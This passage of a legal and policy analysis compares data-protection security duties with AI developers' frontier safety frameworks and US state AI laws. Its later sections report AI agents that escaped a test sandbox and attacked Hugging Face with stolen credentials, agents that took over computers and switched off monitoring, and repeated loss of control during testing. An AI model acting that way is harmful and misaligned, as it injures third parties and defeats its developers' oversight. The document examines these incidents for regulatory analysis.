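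In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in case C-340/21 that a breach does not by itself prove that an organisation's measures were inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risks, not eliminate them. National judges must assess the actual risks and whether the measures suited them, but the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. An expert's report is not always needed to prove this and may not be enough.

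If the evidence is evenly balanced, the organisation therefore loses, just as a British employer does when it cannot show that further safety measures were impracticable. This makes guidance more important, because the easiest way to prove that security was appropriate is to show that it followed well-known advice. An organisation that chose its own method has to persuade a judge that the method was as good. Guidance is therefore near the third step on the scale of hardness, although ignoring it does not create a legal presumption of breach.

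British courts may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it, because the Court decided it after Britain left the EU. But the British text also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

### Hindsight

Lawyers who defend companies after attacks complain that the regulator first finds out how the attacker got in and then searches for a document that recommended closing that gap. Allnutt wrote that a company must in effect follow all guidance all the time, while the regulator needs to find only one lapse. Allnutt and Wijesuriya added that no company can know every publication the regulator might later cite.

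The simplest version of this complaint would be that the guidance did not exist at the time. Three of the notices include enough dates to check this.

| Company | Attack | Examples of earlier guidance cited | Later or undated material cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | June to September 2018 | NIST on multi-factor authentication, 2016; National Cyber Security Centre on stopping attackers from spreading, February 2018 | Blog post by the software company Citrix, April 2019 |
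| Capita | March 2023 | The same National Cyber Security Centre page | Center for Internet Security controls, version 8.1, June 2024 |
| South Staffordshire | September 2020 to August 2022 | NIST guide to handling incidents, 2012 | National Cyber Security Centre pages as they stood in December 2025 |

The later material did little harm. The ICO also cited a 2016 paper in which Citrix had warned of the same weakness, and in the Capita case it explained that the relevant controls had been on the list since 2015. The ICO was more careless in the South Staffordshire notice, which doesn't show what the web pages recommended in 2020. One of them, though, was the February 2018 page that the ICO had already used against British Airways and Capita, and by 2022 no large company could reasonably have called that page obscure.

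The complaint is harder to dismiss when it is about the choice of documents rather than their dates. Suppose a company follows 97 of 100 sensible recommendations. An attacker will probably get in through one of the other three. The regulator will discuss that one in the penalty notice and give much less attention to the 97, even if the company had good reasons to deal with them first.

British Airways similarly argued that the ICO had not considered the situation as it looked at the time, and that a skilled attacker might have found another way in. The ICO replied that it must avoid "reasoning purely with the benefit of hindsight", but that the attack had merely exposed weaknesses the airline could have found and fixed beforehand. The ICO considered it irrelevant whether the attacker might have succeeded by another route.

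That reply is convincing when the company had already identified the problem. British Airways had a policy that required the missing measure, and Capita had three test reports. These documents are better evidence than any public guidance because they show what the company itself knew and thought necessary. The reply would be weaker against a company that had never been warned and had spent its money on other serious risks. None of the five cases clearly involved such a company.

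### Is this strict liability?

The other complaint is that a company will be held liable for any breach, however careful it was. Allnutt and Wijesuriya warned of "strict liability by the back door", referring to a National Cyber Security Centre framework that can rate an organisation red on an outcome because of one bad sign. The ICO worked with that framework when it developed its own guidance. Allnutt and Wijesuriya acknowledged that they did not know whether the ICO used the ratings when deciding on fines.

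The Court of Justice ruled in C-340/21 that not every security breach can be treated as a violation, and in the same month it held in *Deutsche Wohnen* that regulators may impose GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent violations. The ICO likewise wrote that not every breach of security breaks the law, and it found British Airways negligent.

In practice, too, liability is far from strict. Companies reported more than 3,000 ransomware attacks to the regulator in two years, according to Allnutt, and very few of those companies were fined. In May 2026, Enforcement Tracker's *South Staffordshire Plc* listed only 28 British fines under the GDPR, for violations of every kind, out of 3,050 fines in its database.

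But these numbers don't show that the other companies had appropriate security. In Allnutt and Wijesuriya's experience, the regulator tells companies only that it will take no further action, never that they met the requirements. Limited staff may explain many of those decisions. Allnutt suspected that publicity and a poor record with the regulator also affect who gets fined.

The lawyers are probably wrong about security as a whole but right about a short list of basic measures, for which the guidance has become a legal baseline. A large company that lacks multi-factor authentication on remote logins, runs unsupported software or leaves most of its network unmonitored will find it very hard to defend itself legally after an attack. Companies know much less about what the law requires beyond that list, because the regulator publishes detailed accounts of security it found inadequate but none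 of security it found adequate despite a breach.

### What tribunals have not decided

A company can appeal to a tribunal against a fine, but no tribunal has ruled on the security findings in any of these five notices. British Airways paid without admitting liability. Advanced, Capita and South Staffordshire settled and agreed not to appeal.

The discounts give companies a strong reason to settle. The ICO cut South Staffordshire's fine of £1,606,500 by 40 per cent because the company settled early. If an appeal would have cost £300,000 in unrecoverable legal fees, the company would have needed about a 59 per cent chance of getting the whole fine cancelled to make refusing the settlement worthwhile. Capita saved more. The ICO's calculation started from £58 million, and it proposed a fine of £45 million before hearing the company's arguments, but the final fine was £14 million, according to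 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches*.

The few appeals that went ahead suggest that the ICO's findings sometimes need correcting. In 2021 a tribunal cut a pharmacy's fine from £275,000 to £92,000, mainly because the pharmacy had left far fewer patient documents in unlocked containers than the ICO had thought. In 2022 a tribunal halved a £500,000 fine against the electronics retailer DSG, though it agreed that the company's security had been inadequate. The DSG case fell under an older law with a similar duty, and its later appeals concerned whether card numbers without names were personal data.

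Appeals are not easy to win, however. In the pharmacy case, the Court of Appeal held in 2024 that a company that appeals has the burden of proof, and that the tribunal may give weight to the regulator's reasons. A company trying to show that its own method was as good as the published guidance would therefore start at a disadvantage.

Victims' claims for compensation could give judges another chance to decide what Article 32 requires. Nearly 4,000 people have sued Capita in the High Court, and the law firm Leigh Day was acting for more than 6,500 South Staffordshire customers, according to its *Lawyers of data breach victims welcome almost £1 million fine* (2026). But both companies have admitted that their security was inadequate, so the cases may be mostly about how much harm the claimants suffered.

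## What AI companies' safety frameworks say, 2023 to 2026

The ICO judged Capita partly by a response time Capita had set for itself. Developers of the most capable AI models have published much longer sets of rules for themselves, called frontier safety frameworks, which are mostly about disasters that have not happened. A court or regulator that wants to hold a developer to its framework first has to work out what the developer promised, which is often difficult.

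### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. The company names a danger, such as a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, and sets a threshold, the capability at which a model would make that danger severe. It tests its models and promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, if one reaches the threshold. Some safeguards stop customers from misusing the model. Others protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filters.

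OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each danger, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release models that reach High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

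The phrase "sufficiently minimized" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in data protection law. An online commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A judge who consulted the framework to learn what reasonable care requires would also have to interpret "sufficiently minimized".

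The framework has still affected what OpenAI does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, met the framework's Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

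Between those two announcements, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the company's systems. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and required new monitoring that adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved in the breach because it had underestimated what the model could do, and a framework's thresholds are of little use if the company misjudges how close a model is to them.

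### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. One of the people who developed the idea with METR recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a main goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that had declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would have a strong reason to get them ready.

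At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, while at least six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not.

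### Do the frameworks amount to an industry custom?

In *Trimarco*, the shower door case, New York's highest court held that a custom must be fairly well defined but need not be universal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published policies and provides some evidence of a custom.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
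| Oversight of how the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies come closest to a shared rule on biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 all call for stronger safeguards once a model could help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. A developer that released such a model without special safeguards would find it hard to argue that nobody in the industry had thought them necessary.

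Companies agree much less about the risk of models escaping human control. Google DeepMind's policy covered this risk, but Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere left out autonomous models because it considered the research on them too immature.

The counts also depend on which companies belong to the trade. METR compared only companies that had written a policy. This excluded DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, which had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Custom also depends on what companies do, which can differ from the written policies METR compared. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on test results, although it had committed to sharing them.

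### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

METR's table shows whether an element is present but not how firmly a company commits to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure that. It scored each of the twelve companies from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that did not mention a practice scored 0, one that partly addressed it scored 25, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results.

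The study weights the criteria by importance and the four dimensions equally. It also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision found anywhere for each criterion. Suppose there were only two companies and two equally important criteria. If one company scored 75 and 10 and the other 0 and 50, their averages would be 42.5 and 25, but the peer ceiling would be 62.5, the average of 75 and 50.

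| Dimension | Median | Highest-scoring company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve most by copying each other. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, by contrast, even a company that copied everyone else's best provisions would reach only 28 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none described a way to look for dangers not already listed.

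A careful company could still score only 18 per cent, because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious and includes practices that older industries took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues also scored only documents, so a careful company with a short framework could score lower than a careless one with a long framework. Some of the scoring required judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessment, which considered more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas this study put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind.

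The peer ceiling is more useful in a negligence case than the median. A plaintiff could use it to find precautions that at least one competitor had accepted, which suggests they were affordable. This is weaker evidence than the safety glass in *Trimarco*, because landlords had installed the glass, while a company may only have promised a precaution in its framework. The precautions might also be too expensive together, even if each is affordable alone.

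Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "as appropriate", including in clauses about pausing development. They accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but regard that as part of the accountability a framework is supposed to provide.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

The largest change to a framework so far concerned Anthropic's promise to stop. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections.

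Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

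Anthropic's reason is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops, less careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add 4. Stopping would reduce the total unless Anthropic's absence raised its competitors' contribution to at least 5 points. The argument depends on that increase, which is hard to measure, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that it is large. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

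Courts have been unsympathetic to similar arguments. Hand did not excuse tug owners for lacking radios because other owners lacked them too, and the Dutch Supreme Court did not accept other countries' emissions as an excuse for the Netherlands. But a radio protected a tug whatever other tugs did, and a Dutch cut in emissions helps a little even if no other country makes one. Anthropic's argument is different because it says a pause by one company could do net harm, and a court would have to examine that claim on its facts.

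The rewrite also added promises to publish a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, and to get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments", and grades itself on them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, nearly three months early.

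In its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed the reports but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. That preference is reasonable, but it gives up much of the pressure that the original if-then promise was meant to create.

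Even the new conditions can be hard to apply. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, which includes doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met this threshold. But Anthropic based that conclusion on models it expected to build and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold, so one could argue about whether the duty to get an outside review had begun. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. It did so without having made an unconditional promise to pause.

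### Changes at other companies

OpenAI had added its own clause about competitors in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the same revision, OpenAI gave more attention to models that might act against its intentions during internal use. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, explaining that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, since the old Critical threshold for persuasion had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

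By contrast, Google DeepMind that year added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its framework, in version 3.0, although the framework often leaves the response to the company's discretion. Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. But its thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other companies' models already pose might not count.

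xAI's case is harder to defend. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. In July it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

Companies can have good reasons to revise their frameworks. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline led to rushed tests. That may well be true, but a company that relaxes a rule after breaking it should expect suspicion. Anthropic at least publishes marked-up versions, so outsiders can see what it changed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without recording or justifying the changes.

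### Separate documents for legal compliance

Some statutes now require large developers to publish a framework and penalise them for breaking it, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a similar document. Anthropic responded in December 2025 with a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the policy, Anthropic explains that it wants to keep the policy focused on the dangers it considers most important, and that statutes define "catastrophic risk" differently. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive than the compliance document.

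OpenAI did the same in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and covers practices that go further than the law. The new framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's lawyers oversee revisions to it, and the company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

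The split has an innocent explanation, because one text can hardly use three definitions of the same risk. It also lets a company put its most ambitious promises where no statute enforces them and write the enforceable document more cautiously. Keeping two documents is at least less drastic than having no internal rules, the outcome that Minnesota's judges feared in 1898. If a company keeps its voluntary policy only because it believes the policy is not enforceable, the public may still be better off than with no policy.

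The two documents are not fully separate, however. OpenAI states that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the compliance document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. A plaintiff or regulator could therefore argue that the voluntary framework helps explain the compliance document.

Legal requirements can also make a company return to a subject it had dropped. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary framework, and a year later its compliance document included harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as one of four risks. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It describes three tiers of capability, with examples of each, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It suggests that monitoring for manipulation after release may work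 better than testing for it beforehand.

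## State laws that hold AI companies to their own frameworks, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI wrote its compliance document partly because California can now penalise large AI developers for breaking their own frameworks. The state adopted this approach after its governor vetoed a bill that would have held developers to the older standard of reasonable care.

### The bill that would have required reasonable care

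State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed California's legislature in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely.

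The bill listed factors for a court to consider when judging a developer's care, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and whether it was better or worse than those of comparable companies. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer could have followed a weak framework perfectly and still have broken the law. New York's highest court treated custom in much the same way in *Trimarco*, and this approach would have put safety frameworks at the first step on the scale of hardness.

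Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. Eight of California's members of Congress had also taken the unusual step of intervening against the bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

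Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), favoured an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose enough for others to check them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that new state bills also put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

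### Write it, publish it, follow it

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* said the bill would codify commitments that the leading developers had already made voluntarily, and cited those made in Seoul. The legislature added a requirement for outside audits but soon removed it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

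California's *SB 53* places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to a California Assembly committee's summary. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving one of a few listed dangers could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The listed dangers include help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

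The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer that releases a new model must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

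One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any standard or require the developer to follow one. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribed no particular standards for companies' plans. A developer could apparently satisfy this part by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and preferred its own method. But if it writes in its framework that it will follow ISO/IEC 42001, it has to do so, because the statute requires it to comply with its framework. The standard then becomes binding on that company, but not on competitors that haven't promised to follow it.

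SB 53 places the framework directly on the fourth step of the scale. A developer that violates its framework breaks the law, even if what it did instead was just as safe. Under SB 1047, the same developer could have argued that it had taken reasonable care. SB 53 is therefore stricter than SB 1047 about following the framework, though it gives developers far more freedom to choose what they commit to.

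Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Employees can go to court if their employer punishes them for reporting serious dangers, but members of the public cannot sue a company under it for ignoring its framework. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum would have been $50 million for a model trained with $500 million of computing power.

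A $1 million limit on penalties is low for companies of this size. If a company had promised four weeks of testing before each release, and a new model would bring in $5 million a week, skipping the tests would gain it $20 million in sales and risk a penalty of up to $1 million. The company may worry more about an investigation and bad publicity than about the penalty.

### Rewriting the framework

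A company can also change its framework. SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The new version must still address all ten topics, but it can be less strict than the old one, and the law sets no standard for judging the justification.

The 30-day deadline also leaves a gap. Suppose that on 1 March a company shortens its promised testing from four weeks to one week, then releases a model on 10 March and publishes the change on 30 March. It could argue that it followed the framework in force at release. The attorney general could answer that the company must follow its published framework, which still promised four weeks. The wording doesn't clearly settle this. But the company would struggle to hide the change for long, because the report it publishes with the model must describe the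 steps it took under its framework.

These rules still improve on purely voluntary frameworks, some of which companies had weakened without recording or explaining the changes. Under SB 53, a company that lowers its standards must publish the change and the reason for it. If customers, investors and legislators don't object, the company is legally bound only to the lower standard.

### New York and Illinois

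New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, and amendments agreed with the legislature removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The RAISE Act's duties start on 1 January 2027. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

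Illinois approved a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows where the three states' laws differ from each other and from the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit or evaluation | Required | Optional, but the developer must disclose its practice | Optional, but the developer must disclose its practice | Required |
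| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life (California Assembly, 2025).

The most important difference is that Illinois requires an outside evaluation. In California, the attorney general may have trouble learning that a company broke its framework, since the evidence is usually inside the company. A yearly evaluation makes violations easier to find. The Illinois law still has the basic weakness of this approach, because an evaluator who checks a company against an undemanding framework may have nothing to report.

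CSIS observed that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. This is a reason to expect that few companies will struggle to comply with these laws as written, but it also means the laws have the same gaps as the companies' own practices.

### A defence for following NIST's framework

Some states have used an outside document instead of the company's own framework, usually the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the federal standards agency, published in 2023. It is voluntary advice for organisations of every kind on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks.

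A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans a few uses of AI, such as systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. Companies have a defence if they substantially complied with NIST's framework, or another recognised one, and discovered the violation through an internal review. For example, a software company that had followed such a framework would not be liable under this law if its own review found that one of its teams had deliberately designed a tenant-screening program to reject applicants of a certain religion. The defence resembles Ohio's safe harbour for data security, but it protects companies only against the state's claims under this law, so a rejected tenant who sues under another law can still win.

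Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something equivalent. A company that followed one of these documents could also use that fact as part of its defence if the attorney general sued. But according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, the state postponed the law, and a working group later proposed a revision that did not mention outside standards.

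NIST's framework works better as a legal defence than as a legal duty. It describes how to organise risk management but doesn't set how safe a system must be, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same product. A court can reasonably count a company's effort to follow the framework in its favour, but it is harder to punish a company for failing to comply with such general advice.

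A Washington bill would presume that companies following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 meet their legal duties, much like the European presumption of conformity. A New York bill would let the attorney general decide which standards count. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product liability suits if they follow industry best practice.

Fryc also argues that courts already use NIST's framework to define reasonable care, even where no statute mentions it. The evidence is thin, because the decisions Fryc cites on how courts treat industry standards date from 1994 to 2021, before the framework existed. They show only that a court could use the framework as evidence, as courts have long done with other standards.

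### The missing risk tiers

The first public disputes over SB 53 have been about whether OpenAI followed the framework it wrote for the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations. In the framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess new models for several dangers and place them in risk tiers that determine which safeguards they need. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports for OpenAI's next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

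OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, rating Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not cover the risk of losing control of a model, which the newer document includes.

The accusation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI might have kept its promise by assigning the tiers internally without publishing them. It would still have to explain why the reports contained no summary of the loss-of-control assessment, since SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments at release. The Midas Project can read only what OpenAI publishes, but the attorney general could ask for the internal records. If the state proved all three violations, the penalties could total up to $3 million.

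In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI's breach of another company's systems, and on 29 September he served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November, but the title page of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

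### An attack below the reporting threshold

That breach took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the outside world. AI agents running on the models got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

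California officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho noted. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, loss of control of a model and theft or tampering with its weights, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and no estimate put the damage near $1 billion.

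The remaining kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes a sandbox through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived its developer, so it may not fit this definition. Later, in October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which looks closer to the definition. The public cannot check whether OpenAI also reported this to the state under SB 53, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

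SB 53 addresses unreleased models by requiring frameworks to cover the risks of internal use. But a company could argue that testing a model is part of developing it, not using it. The law also sets no safety requirements of its own for sandboxes, so if a framework said little about how the company isolates models during tests, a failure of isolation might not violate the framework.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not agents that took over a stranger's computers for processing power without reading confidential information, or agents that attacked OpenAI's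 own systems. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents did both.

Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill would probably have worked better in this case, because its duties started before training and it required developers to report some incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. European law also had a lower reporting threshold. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable under the AI Act.

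### California's proposal for a state baseline

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its main recommendation is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

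Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Five months earlier, CSIS had found that mandatory shutdown had lost support and that states could not agree on outside evaluations.

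The report has no legal force, and most of its proposals need legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act that month and said trust must come from "verification, not pinky promises", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California has already passed two laws that could help. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

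A state baseline would fix the main weakness of SB 53, because a company could no longer reduce its duty below that baseline by editing its own document. Auditors could also check the company against something other than its own promises. But the baseline would be hard to write. Requiring "adequate" containment would bring back the uncertainty of SB 1047, while a detailed baseline would require the state to know which tests and safeguards work. The companies hold most of that knowledge, as the factories did when they supplied emissions data to the bureau in Seville.

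### The case for keeping disclosure

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, appeared eight days before California's recommendations and defends the thinking behind SB 53. According to the report, legislators who act before they understand a fast-changing technology may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Until then, companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own methods.

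The British noise code gives this argument some support. It set a limit that proved too high, and employers who relied on it escaped liability while their workers lost their hearing. An official AI baseline could protect companies in the same way if the state set it badly or was slow to update it. Published frameworks also let legislators compare several approaches before making one compulsory.

But disclosure rules can produce evidence only if they cover the important facts. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned this through an investigation, after a victim noticed one of the attacks. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better incident reporting, stronger outside evaluation and a response to recursive self-improvement. One of the report's writers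 has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, though both finished their work on it before moving.

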